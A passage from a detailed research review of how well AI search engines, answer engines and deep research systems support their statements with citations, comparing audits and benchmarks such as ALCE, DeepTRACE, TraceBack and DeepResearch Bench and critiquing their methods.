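The loss on tables is therefore probably real. The 13.4-point gap between tables and paragraphs without a short answer, calculated without YouChat, is probably real too, with a margin of about 6 to 11 points. But the extra losses, which come closest to isolating the effect of combining information, could be due to chance. The similar results from all four engines make chance a slightly less likely explanation, but they are weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be because every engine answered the same questions.

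Liu and colleagues published their annotations, so anyone could compare statements with one citation to statements with several. That comparison would address citation support in multi-source answers more directly than Wikipedia's formatting does.

### Support in Google's AI Overviews

None of the main audits from 2025 and 2026 breaks down citation support by answer format (paragraph, list or table) or by whether a question needs one source or several. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) reports that there are still few audits of generative search engines. Most of the larger audits now use AI models as judges and check a small sample of their judgments against human judgments.

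Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, have received the most attention. Three audits from 2026 reached very different figures:

| Audit | What the judge checked | Text that could support it | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) | Atomic claims | All pages cited in the Overview | 89% |
| Oumi | Individual claims | The fragments that the links pointed to | 67% |
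| Agnoli and colleagues | Statements with citations | The pages cited for that statement | 47%, or 57% after correction |

The highest support rate comes from the most lenient method. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* splits answers into single facts and accepts support from any page the Overview cites, even if the link is attached to another sentence. Most of the failures, 6.98% of all claims, were facts that no cited page mentioned. Cited pages contradicted another 2.66% and disagreed with one another about 1.39%. The failure rate was much higher for climate questions, at 48.23%, mainly because of searches for the weather. Google takes temperatures and wind speeds from structured data feeds, and the text of the cited pages doesn't contain those values, so an answer can be correct even when its citations don't support it.

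In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. An automatic classifier found support for 47.1% of the statements it could check. The classifier was stricter than human judges, and correcting for its errors raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% interval 45.3% to 68.6%). In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google's AI Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

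That estimate leaves out factual statements with no citation, which made up a fifth of all statements in the Overviews. The 2023 audit counted such statements as failures, and doing the same here lowers the corrected figure to about 40%, below the 51.5% from 2023. However, the two audits used different questions and judges, so the difference does not establish that citations have become worse.

Oumi provides better evidence of a decline. It put questions from the SimpleQA benchmark to two versions of Google's system. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers without full support also rose, from 37% to 56%. A more accurate model evidently doesn't guarantee better citations, even on simple questions.

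### Deep research systems

Deep research systems run many searches and combine the results in a long report, so any general difficulty with combined answers should appear in their reports. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public engines and research modes in August 2025 on 303 questions, some from debates and some from experts. It used GPT-5 to compare every statement with every source the engine listed.

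In OpenAI's own products, longer research came with better citations. With ordinary web search, GPT-5 listed 13.5 sources per answer, and 58.9% of its relevant statements had no support in any of them. In deep research mode, it listed 18.3 sources per answer, and 12.5% of its relevant statements lacked support. The share of accurate citations rose from 31.4% to 79.1%.

Other research modes did much worse. The share of relevant statements without support was 53.6% for Gemini, 74.6% for YouChat, 90.2% for Copilot and 97.5% for Perplexity. Perplexity's figure is hard to accept because 58% of its citations were accurate, which is three or four of the about six citations in each answer. For both figures to be right, nearly all the accurate citations would have to be attached to statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant, such as introductions.

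The method also undercounts support in answers that combine sources. Venkit and colleagues compared each statement with one source at a time, so a statement whose support is split between two pages counts as unsupported. Their AI judge's ratings correlated only moderately with people's (0.62 over 100 checks). The difference between GPT-5's two modes is probably too large for these flaws to explain, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

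Some citations fail because the web address doesn't work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked whether cited addresses worked and, if not, whether the Internet Archive had ever saved a copy. For two deep research systems, 10.7% of addresses had probably never existed, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. Gemini's deep research system accounts for the difference. It supplied most of the addresses in its group, and 13.3% of its addresses were apparently invented. OpenAI's deep research system had a rate of 3.5%, lower than any of the four OpenAI search models in the comparison.

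*DRACO* (2026) is a Perplexity benchmark of 100 difficult research tasks based on requests from the company's users. Each task has about 39 marking criteria written by experts, of which about five concern citations. Scores for citation quality ranged from 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 64.6% for Perplexity's own system running on Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini's deep research system scored 51.5%, and OpenAI's, running on o3, scored 45.8%.

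The scoring criteria reward citations to primary documents, such as a company's official filings, but do not require every statement to be checked against its source, so these scores do not measure citation recall. A report could cite all the right documents and still misstate what they contain. The scores also depend on the judge. The overall score of Perplexity's best system fell from 70.5% to 50.4% when GPT-5.2 replaced Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, although that system stayed in first place. Every task involves substantial research, so there are no simple questions for comparison.

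### The closest substitutes for the 2023 breakdown

Agnoli and colleagues grouped their health questions by the number of criteria physicians had written for each, a rough measure of how much a good answer has to cover. Before correction, the share of supported statements was 52.2% for questions with two or three criteria, 47.4% for four to seven, and 46.3% for eight or more.

This 5.9-point drop is in the expected direction, but it may reflect harder medical questions as well as more material. The significance test also treats every statement as independent, even though many come from the same Overview, so the result is less certain than it appears. However, the comparison leaves out answers with no citations, which were more common for the most complex questions (10.6%) than for the simplest (4.2%). Including them would widen the gap.

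Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, gave 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten models with web search and checked more than 760,000 citations. Overall, 30.6% failed, in most cases because the cited page did not contain the claim at all. The failure rate was 33.7% in answers with one to five citations and 28.2% in answers with more than twenty.

Answers with more citations had slightly better ones, but differences between the models could explain this pattern, since some cite more than others. Comparisons between models from the same company are more informative. Claude Sonnet gave 12.7 citations per answer and Claude Haiku gave 5.3, but their failure rates were similar (13.1% and 12.3%). Perplexity's reasoning model gave half as many citations as its standard model and had a much lower failure rate (18.0% against 34.1%). The number of citations in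 an answer therefore seems to be a poor guide to their quality.

Seo and colleagues also sorted the questions by whether they asked for a fact, an explanation, instructions, a comparison or an opinion. Failure rates depended more on the model than on the type of question. This is some evidence that failure rates aren't much higher for comparisons, which usually draw on several facts. But a comparison may need only one review page, and the researchers removed citations whose text was entirely a table. They also judged each page separately, against the main claim of the sentence that cited it.

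The number of sources in a whole answer is becoming less useful as a measure. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited 2,848 answers about politics, health and the environment. ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 different sources per answer, and Gemini, which cited the fewest, averaged 7.3. Nearly all answers of this kind draw on several pages, but each sentence may still depend on only one.

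## Benchmarks with list and table answers

In a benchmark with a fixed document collection, unlike an audit of public engines, researchers know which passages each model received and can swap in better ones. The best-known example is ALCE, from 2023, which includes a set of questions with lists for answers. Schreieder and colleagues found nine later studies that used it and two that used the next most popular benchmark. ChatGPT's citation recall on ALCE's list questions was very low, but the reasons are not entirely clear.

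### Three sets of questions

Gao and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of three existing datasets:

| Dataset | Type of question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Ambiguous | When did the US break away from England? |
| QAMPARI | List | Which films have Gong Li as a member of their cast? |
| ELI5 | Explanation | How do student loans affect getting a mortgage? |

A good answer to the ASQA example gives both the declaration of independence in 1776 and the peace treaty of 1783. QAMPARI questions have 13 correct answers on average, with the evidence spread over different Wikipedia passages. The ELI5 questions come from the Reddit forum that Liu and colleagues also used.

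ALCE's documents are 100-word passages. ASQA and QAMPARI share 21 million of them, from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and ELI5 has 899 million from the wider web. Gao and colleagues chose short passages because people can check them quickly and more of them fit into a prompt. The short passages make ALCE stricter than an audit of public engines, which cite whole pages and get credit if the evidence is anywhere on them.

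In the main test, a search program picked the five most relevant passages for each question. The model had to answer from these and cite between one and three of them in each sentence. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, scored as follows:

| Dataset | Correctness | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| QAMPARI | 20.8 | 20.5 | 20.9 |
| ELI5 | 12.0 | 51.1 | 50.0 |

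The correctness column uses a different measure in each row. For ASQA, it is the share of expected short answers that appear in the reply. For ELI5, it is the share of three claims from a reference answer that also appear in the reply. For QAMPARI, it is the share of the correct names that the model found, but any five earn full marks because many users only want a few examples.

Other models also had their highest citation recall on ASQA and their lowest on QAMPARI. GPT-4 scored 68.5% on ASQA, 44.0% on ELI5 and 25.9% on QAMPARI, and the open model LLaMA-2-70B-Chat scored 62.9%, 38.3% and 15.1%.

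Gao and colleagues picked all three ALCE datasets because their questions need several sources, so ALCE has no single-source questions for comparison. The datasets also differ in their documents and in how well the search worked. The 53-point difference between ASQA and QAMPARI therefore doesn't measure the effect of combining sources.

Human judges found a similar difference between ASQA and ELI5 in a sample of ChatGPT's answers, with citation recall of 74.7% for ASQA and 50.8% for ELI5. Errors by the entailment model therefore probably don't explain the gap. The judges did not assess any QAMPARI answers.

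One of ALCE's checks supports the suspicion from the 2023 audit that copying leads to good citations. Gao and colleagues scored an "answer" made up of the first two sentences of the top passage, with a citation to that passage. On ASQA, its citation recall was 98.7%, but it contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers.

### Why the list score is hard to interpret

ALCE scores each name in a list as a separate statement. If a model names five of Gong Li's films, one missing source cannot fail the whole list, as it could if the list were scored as one sentence. Most names need only one passage for support, such as one that lists Gong Li in the cast of *Mulan*. The list as a whole draws on several sources, but most of its statements don't, so a low score here is weak evidence about how well a model cites statements that need several sources together.

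A more obvious explanation is that most of the names were wrong. Only 20.8% of ChatGPT's names were on the dataset's list of correct answers. Few passages will support a wrong name, so nearly all the others would count as unsupported whatever ChatGPT cited. Citation recall was almost the same, at 20.5%, as one would expect if ChatGPT cited its correct names well and had no evidence for the rest.

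But another experiment shows that wrong names are only part of the explanation. Gao and colleagues replaced the top five passages with the five from the top 100 that together contained the most correct answers. The share of correct names rose to 36.9%, while citation recall rose only to 24.1%. At least 12.8% of the names, more than a third of the correct ones, must therefore have been correct but unsupported.

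This could mean that ChatGPT cited the wrong passages, but the researchers chose the replacement passages by checking which correct answers they contained, apparently by matching text. A passage can mention *Mulan* without mentioning Gong Li, so ChatGPT might name the film correctly without any passage to support it.

The entailment model may also be at fault. A list item such as "Mulan" becomes a claim only when combined with the question, and entailment models are trained mostly on full sentences. The human judges saw only ASQA and ELI5 answers, so the study did not measure how often the automatic verdicts on list items were right.

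The citation failures on QAMPARI seem to have been systematic. In one test, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question, and the researchers kept the one with the highest citation recall. This raised recall from 73.6% to 84.8% on ASQA and from 51.1% to 69.3% on ELI5, but only from 20.5% to 21.2% on QAMPARI. If each answer had five names, and each name had an independent 20.5% chance of support in every draft, the best of four drafts would average about 39%. Similarity between ChatGPT's drafts would reduce the gain, but the drafts were probably similar on all three datasets. Either missing evidence or a judge that kept rejecting the same valid citations would produce this pattern.

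### Better passages and more of them

Search results kept the maximum possible score for list answers low. On QAMPARI's correctness measure, a model that used everything in the top five passages would score 31.6. That maximum would rise to 49.7 with the top 20 passages and 65.6 with the top 100. ChatGPT scored 20.8 with the top five, so it also missed many of the answers those passages contained.

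The ceiling applies only to answers taken from the passages. Without passages, ChatGPT scored 32.9, because it could answer from memory and gave 17 names per question instead of five. The share of names that were correct barely changed, at 19.8%. When Gao and colleagues then searched for a passage to cite for each name, citation recall was 10.0%.

If poor search were the main cause of poor citations, the best five passages should have raised citation recall a lot. They mostly improved correctness:

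| Dataset | Correctness, top five | Correctness, best five | Citation recall, top five (%) | Citation recall, best five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 40.4 | 48.9 | 73.6 | 74.5 |
| QAMPARI | 20.8 | 37.0 | 20.5 | 24.1 |
| ELI5 | 12.0 | 21.3 | 51.1 | 57.8 |

The gap in citation recall between ASQA and QAMPARI shrank by less than three points. Better search would have helped ChatGPT give more complete answers, but this result suggests it would have improved the citations only slightly. The weakness in how the researchers chose the passages also applies here, so the true effect of good passages could be larger.

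Giving the models more passages helped GPT-4's citations but not ChatGPT's. For this comparison, Gao and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT that accepts longer prompts:

| Citation recall (%) | ChatGPT, 5 passages | ChatGPT, 20 passages | GPT-4, 5 passages | GPT-4, 20 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 76.2 | 73.7 | 68.5 | 73.0 |
| QAMPARI | 20.7 | 19.4 | 25.9 | 27.4 |
| ELI5 | 44.6 | 43.4 | 44.0 | 48.5 |

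These are single runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Both models found more of the list answers with 20 passages. ChatGPT's QAMPARI correctness rose from 21.1 to 26.4, and GPT-4's rose from 22.2 to 29.6. The ceiling rose much more, by 18 points, so neither model made full use of the additional passages.

### List answers from newer models

The models tested in ALCE are now several generations old, and some later work with the benchmark leaves out the lists. *FineRef* (2026), a method for getting models to find and correct their own citation errors, focuses on ASQA and ELI5. Progress on those two datasets may not carry over to lists. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 models on tasks with long prompts, including ASQA and QAMPARI with prompts long enough to hold hundreds of passages. Scores on ASQA and QAMPARI were not correlated across models, so a model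 that did well on ASQA's ambiguous questions was no more likely to do well on QAMPARI's lists.

Yen and colleagues averaged correctness and citation quality into one score, which makes it hard to tell whether poor answers or poor citations caused a low score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, often answered the question but left out the citation markers. This fails anyone who wants to check the answer, but a clearer instruction might fix it.

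There is much better evidence of progress in finding the items on a list. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests research agents on 900 difficult questions to be answered from the open web. Some have a single answer and others require a complete list. One of the list questions asks for every country that had between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. An agent has to collect candidates, check each one against all the conditions, and decide when to stop looking.

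The main results are for models from late 2025, so current ones probably do better:

| System | Exactly right (%) | Entirely wrong (%) | F<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1 | 10.0 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2 | 14.1 | 79.0 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2 | 20.1 | 66.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0 | 50.7 | 40.2 |

F<sub>1</sub> here combines the share of submitted answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that the system found. It does not measure citations. Gemini's deep research system gave exactly the right answer to about two-thirds of the questions, whereas ChatGPT in 2023 got a fifth of its QAMPARI names right. The improvement is clearly large, but the questions and documents differ too much to measure it.

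Complete lists are still harder to produce than mostly correct ones. Gemini included every required item but added at least one wrong one in 10.3% of its answers, and another 13.7% were partly right but incomplete.

DeepSearchQA grades only the final answer, so it does not measure whether citations for list items have improved as much as the items themselves. However, Gupta and colleagues describe errors that would affect citations. In one case, Gemini found all the European countries that met a question's conditions but couldn't find exact figures for the goods they transported, so it estimated the amounts and ranked the countries wrongly. No page could support that ranking because it was based on Gemini's own estimates. On another question, GPT-5 Pro found the right spreadsheet but failed because it could not open it.

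### Which cells support an answer

If an answer comes from a large table, a link to the page may leave the reader with hundreds of cells to search. Some researchers therefore ask models to cite individual cells. They must then decide which cells count as evidence, and the cell that contains the answer is often not enough. For example, if a table gives an event's start and end times, the answer "50 seconds" depends on both cells, though neither contains that number.

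Anvekar, Park and colleagues (2026), in *TRACEBACK*, define the goal as the smallest set of cells that is sufficient to derive the answer. They distinguish explicit cells, whose values appear in the answer, from implicit ones, which a reader needs only for the steps in between. One of their examples asks which renewable energy source is the most efficient among those that cost at most 50 per megawatt-hour and have a scalability of at least 3. Their answer is wind power, with an efficiency of 30–45%. The table below lists the sources from most to least efficient. Bold marks the cells that a full citation would need, in addition to the column headings:

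| Source | Efficiency (%) | Cost per MWh | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Geothermal** | 90+ | 50–80 | **2** |
| **Hydropower** | 70–90 | **40–70** | 3 |
| **Wind power** | **30–45** | **20–40** | **5** |
| **Solar power** | **15–20** | 30–50 | 4 |

The answer depends on ten of the table's sixteen cells but contains only two of them, the name "Wind power" and its efficiency. Wind's cost and scalability show that it meets the conditions. The rest of the ten rule out the other sources. Solar is less efficient than wind, so a reader doesn't need to know whether it meets the conditions. Hydropower and geothermal are more efficient, so the citation has to show that each fails a condition.

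The hydropower cell also shows a problem with the answer. Anvekar and colleagues exclude hydropower, presumably because its cost ranges from 40 to 70 and the top of that range is above 50. But some hydropower costs less than 50. If that is enough to meet the condition, hydropower is the right answer, because its scalability of 3 is just high enough and its efficiency is far higher than wind's. A reader who saw only the two cells with wind's name and efficiency would have no reason to suspect this.

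The smallest set of cells to cite isn't always unique. Under the stricter reading of the cost criterion, either geothermal's cost or its scalability is enough to exclude it. Under the looser reading, its cost passes because the range starts at exactly 50, so only its scalability of 2 excludes it. The scalability cell is therefore the safer one to cite.

Calling one item in a table the "most efficient" is a claim about every row, so the evidence for it includes the less efficient items. A citation can reasonably cover all the rows of a four-row table, but with 400 rows it would be more practical to cite the relevant columns and state the filter.

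### How well models find the cells

TraceBack is both a method for citing cells and a test of that method. The method uses a language model to pick the relevant columns, drop rows that fail the question's conditions, and split the question into smaller ones. It then finds the cells that answer each smaller question and matches them to phrases in the answer. Because it drops rows early, the method would probably omit the hydropower and geothermal cells in the example above, even though the answer depends on them.

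Anvekar and colleagues tested whether systems could identify the table cells that support an answer. They used about 1,500 examples, roughly 500 from each of three datasets. ToTTo and FetaQA use Wikipedia tables, and AITQA uses tables from airlines' annual reports. The systems received a question, its answer and one table. The researchers labelled the correct cells by hand because the existing labels were poor. In samples of 500, they found error rates of 21.7% for ToTTo and 55.3% for FetaQA. For example, one FetaQA question asks in which films an actress played Cathy, and the old labels included cells about a film in which she played someone else.

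The scores below are for cells, with GPT-4o as the underlying model. Precision is the share of cited cells that were correct, and recall is the share of correct cells that the system cited:

| Method | ToTTo, precision / recall (%) | FetaQA, precision / recall (%) | AITQA, precision / recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a few examples | 14.5 / 10.1 | 27.4 / 17.8 | 2.2 / 4.3 |
| Search for relevant rows, then GPT-4o | 39.8 / 37.0 | 52.1 / 46.2 | 32.0 / 66.7 |
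| TraceBack | 74.2 / 67.1 | 89.8 / 78.8 | 52.4 / 95.2 |

Splitting the question accounts for a good part of the gain. Without that step, precision on FetaQA fell to 65.4% and recall to 68.3%. Dropping rows and columns helped on the Wikipedia tables, but on the airline tables precision was much higher without it, at 86.3%. Anvekar and colleagues describe dropping rows and columns as generally beneficial, which seems too generous for financial tables.

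The scores for simple prompting are suspiciously low. On the airline tables, GPT-4o cited 94.3% of the correct columns but only 4.3% of the correct rows. This pattern would appear if the model counted rows from a different starting point than the annotators, which is easy to do in tables with several layers of headings. If so, the model may have found many of the right cells but given them the wrong row numbers. TraceBack's lead over simple prompting would then overstate how much better it is at finding evidence.

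*VITAB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of table format on how well models cite cells. The questions and tables came from HiTab, a dataset in which people had already marked the evidence. The study used 200 tables in each of three formats: images, Markdown (plain text with bars between the columns) and JSON (a text format that labels and nests the values). Each model received the question and the correct answer and had to name the supporting cells, such as "E7", so a wrong citation could not result from a wrong answer.

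In a separate test, the models had to answer the questions themselves. The table shows averages for four small open models, each with about four billion parameters, over three styles of prompt:

| Format | Questions answered correctly (%) | Correct cells (%) | Correct rows (%) | Correct columns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 48.7 | 33.9 | 61.0 | 44.2 |
| Markdown | 55.1 | 25.6 | 71.6 | 30.0 |
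| JSON | 55.2 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 26.2 |

With images and Markdown, the models found the right row more often than the right column. The caption about Manny Trillo went wrong in the same way, with the right row but the wrong column. The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether their citations were correct. For images, it averaged 81%, but only 34% of the cell citations were correct.

Larger models did much better on two of the formats. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 70.1% on images and 59.0% on Markdown when told to reason step by step. The four-billion-parameter version scored 44.4% and 49.0%. These are open models, and the strongest commercial ones may well do better.

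On JSON, the larger Qwen model scored 1.0%, and no model scored above 2%. Alqurnawi and colleagues suggest that JSON lacks the visual structure that helps models locate a cell. That may be part of the reason, but the small models answered 55% of the questions correctly from the same JSON, so they could evidently find much of the information. The near-zero scores suggest that the models had trouble converting a position in nested text into a label such as "E7". An engine that cited the row and column by name might avoid much of this problem.

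Both tests require more precise citations than most public engines attempt. If an engine links to a page with the right table, an annotator can find the cell and mark the statement as supported, so poor cell citation would not in itself explain the low recall for table questions in the 2023 audit. Recall could be low because engines confuse two columns when writing the answer, which makes the statement false. Both tests use one table at a time, so neither measures how engines handle answers that need cells from two tables.

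### From fixed documents to the open web

Fixed documents let researchers change one part of a system and keep the rest the same. This allowed Gao and colleagues to compare the effect of better passages on answers with their effect on citations, and Alqurnawi and colleagues to rule out wrong answers as the cause of wrong citations.

These tests can't reproduce the engine's own choice of sources, which can vary widely from one run to the next. For *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research system the same question about cybersecurity ten times on one day in April 2026. A typical report cited 79 different web addresses. For each pair of reports, the researchers divided the number of addresses cited in both by the number cited in at least one. The median was just over 0.01, so two typical reports shared only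 one or two addresses.

The reports agreed more on the people, organisations, products and other named things they discussed, for which the same measure had a median of 0.12. The results cover only one system and one question, and two web addresses can lead to pages with much the same content. Pykälä and Kaski also could not tell how much of the variation came from the search and how much from the writing.

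A model's citation recall on ALCE's 100-word passages may not predict its recall well on pages it finds itself. Those pages may be longer, contradict one another, or hold their data in a spreadsheet that the system can't open. An audit that runs each question only once has a related weakness, because a second run might cite almost entirely different pages.

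## Experiments on the number of documents behind an answer

A system that combines several documents must find them, condense them and assemble the results into one text. Researchers test which of these steps damages the citations by varying the number of documents or recording what each part of a system received and wrote. Their results suggest that search misses many of the documents a combined answer needs, but that most unsupported statements are introduced during writing. In one experiment, citation scores also fell sharply as models searched more, although the scoring method may explain part of the fall.

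### Finding every document a question needs

To measure search separately from writing, researchers need questions whose sources are already known. *LitTraceQA*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), provides a set of these drawn from recent papers on machine learning, computer vision and language processing. (This is not the Liu who led the 2023 audit.) A system has to return the papers that contain the answer, the place in each paper, and the answer itself, and it gets a separate score for each. One question asks how much two robot-control methods improved success rates, and on how many real-world tasks. One paper reports 28% on twelve tasks and the other 42.5% on four, so a system that found only one paper could answer only half the question.

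Ise, Kumagai and colleagues (2026), in *Lit3R*, built a search system for this benchmark, which covers 27,487 papers. Of the 55 practice questions, 26 needed one paper and 29 needed between three and nine, with a median of four. The table gives the average share of the needed papers that appeared among the top results:

| Results considered | Questions that need one paper | Questions that need several |
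|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.846 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.585 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.746 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.836 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.940 |

The first row exaggerates the difference, because a single result can't include every paper when a question needs several. If a question needs four papers, a search that puts one of them first scores 0.25. Given how many papers these questions needed, even a perfect search would have averaged no more than 0.29, so 0.222 is at least three-quarters of the possible score. The top result was probably a needed paper almost as often for these questions as for the other kind.

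The second row is a fairer comparison because more than half of the multi-paper questions needed four papers or fewer. With five results, a perfect search would have scored at least 0.78, but the actual search scored 0.585. An engine that read only those five results would have missed about 40% of the papers it needed on multi-paper questions and none on single-paper questions.

Reading further down the search results helps, but it isn't enough when the search uses the question alone. When Ise and colleagues searched this way, recall on multi-paper questions reached only 0.647 after 50 results. A question often names one paper but not the related ones, which may share few words with the question. The researchers therefore took the most promising papers and looked for others with similar abstracts, overlapping reference lists or shared keywords, which raised recall to 0.940. They tuned the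 system on the same 55 questions they used to test it, so the figures are probably a little high.

Finding the papers did not guarantee a good answer. On the 71 questions of the official test, the system scored an F<sub>1</sub> of 0.992 for identifying the right papers but 0.737 for locating the evidence inside them. It answered every multiple-choice question correctly but got only 31% of table cells right. Ise and colleagues did not establish why it did so poorly on tables. Search can hardly be the main reason, given how well the system identified the papers. Only about half of the rows matched the expected ones, so some cells may have failed because the system chose or named the rows differently.

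*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) separated search from writing more directly. A small model that runs on a laptop had to write cited briefs on 63 research questions, each based on a published paper. The search was meant to find the works in that paper's reference list, all of which were in the collection. It found 43% of them on average. The model cited more than 90% of those it received, so nearly all the omissions came from the search.

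Supplying the right papers raised the share of them that the model cited from about 40% to 60%, but made little difference to whether the citations supported the text. When the model was given the first 1,500 characters of each source, 58% of its cited claims had support, both with the right papers and with the search results. A second automatic judge put the figures at 65% with the right papers and 61% with the search results. This agrees with the ALCE experiment, in which better passages improved ChatGPT's answers much more than its citations.

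### Summaries of two to ten documents

After retrieval, a model has to condense the documents. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) tested this step with five models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The models received between two and ten documents and had to summarise their content on a particular subtopic. Up to 45% of the content counted as hallucinated in summaries of news articles, and up to 75% in summaries of conversations.

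Those figures are less alarming than they sound because the study defined hallucination broadly. An earlier project had generated the documents from lists of known facts, and Belem and colleagues counted a point as hallucinated if it matched none of the facts on the chosen subtopic. This included true remarks about other subtopics and vague closing sentences. When the researchers read more than 700 points, they found that most errors were irrelevant or uninformative. In the news summaries, between 9% and 37% of each model's errors misrepresented a detail, and no more than 9% were fabrications.

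The number of documents had little effect on the rate of hallucination. The rate changed by no more than about five points between two documents and ten for most models, and by up to ten points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The effect on completeness was larger, with models leaving out more of the relevant facts as the number of documents grew.

Belem and colleagues also asked the models about subtopics that none of the documents discussed and told them to reply "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway about 79% of the time and GPT-4o about 44%, and this error became more common as the number of documents grew. An answer engine that made the same error would give users unsupported statements when its search had found nothing relevant.

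Despite its title, the study has no summaries of single documents for comparison. The researchers themselves read only two-document summaries, so their reading can't show whether fabrication becomes more common with ten documents. Later work on systems that write long reports found that invented content was more common, and much of that work uses the same set of tasks.

### DeepResearch Bench

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 demanding research tasks collected from experts in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. The mix of topics follows that of about 44,000 real requests to a chatbot. To score the citations in a report, a language model pairs each statement with each page it cites, removes repeated facts, and judges whether the page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of these pairs that pass, and the number of effective citations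 is the average count that pass per task.

Citation accuracy is closer to precision than to recall, because a statement without a link can't lower it. These are some of the first results:

| System | Citation accuracy (%) | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7 | 32.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 81.8 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4 | 111.2 |
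| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0 | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 39.4 | 8.4 |

As in the audit by Seo and colleagues, the number of citations did not reliably indicate their quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more than three times as many supported citations in deep research mode as with ordinary search, at almost the same accuracy. Sonar Reasoning Pro, the least accurate system tested, gave only about eight.

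Other comparisons favour systems that cite less. On a separate set of questions from experts, Rao and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 cited 46 web addresses per answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro cited 11, but 8.5% of GPT-5.1's addresses failed to load, compared with 4.2% of Gemini's. In Chinese legal research reports, *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) found that richer evidence was associated with lower citation trustworthiness. It attributes this to the added opportunities for error when a system cites more authorities without checking them. However, the systems in these comparisons also differ in other ways.

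In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to check two open systems' full logs from the 100 tasks for several kinds of error. One was "synthesis hallucination", in which a system lacks evidence for part of the report and fills the gap with claims that its sources barely support. GPT-5 found this in 25 reports from the system that itself runs on GPT-5 and in 80 from the one that runs on the model Step-3.5-Flash.

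The citation scores of the two systems were much closer, at 0.47 and 0.41. One reason may be that a single invented claim was enough to flag a whole report. Another is that a score based on links can't include invented claims without links. GPT-5 may also have been lenient with reports it had written.

### Citation scores fall as models search more

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, provide the most direct test of whether more searching harms citations. They first compared 14 models on questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence. The results for eight of the models show how little the first two checks reveal about the third:

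| Model | Working links (%) | Relevant pages (%) | Passed the fact check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

Citations from the leading models nearly always lead to a page about the right subject, but that page often doesn't contain the cited fact. The models' exact ranking is less certain. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 questions, but the share on which each model produced a cited report, such as 83.3% or 16.7%, fits 30 questions per model, not 130.

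They then took two of the models and varied the maximum number of tool calls. A tool call is a single action by the model, such as running a search. The share of citations that passed the fact check fell for both:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
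| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

At every level, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were relevant. The models kept finding relevant pages but cited them for more and more facts that the pages did not contain.

Onweller and colleagues do not report the number of citations behind each percentage, but some samples seem to have been small. GPT-5.4's 78.6% matches 11 out of 14, and Claude's scores at 10 calls fit a sample of 39. With 14 citations, the margin of error is about 21 points either way. GPT-5.4's fall of 62 points is too large for chance to explain. Chance might explain Claude's fall of 22 points, although its scores decline at nearly every step, which chance alone would seldom produce.

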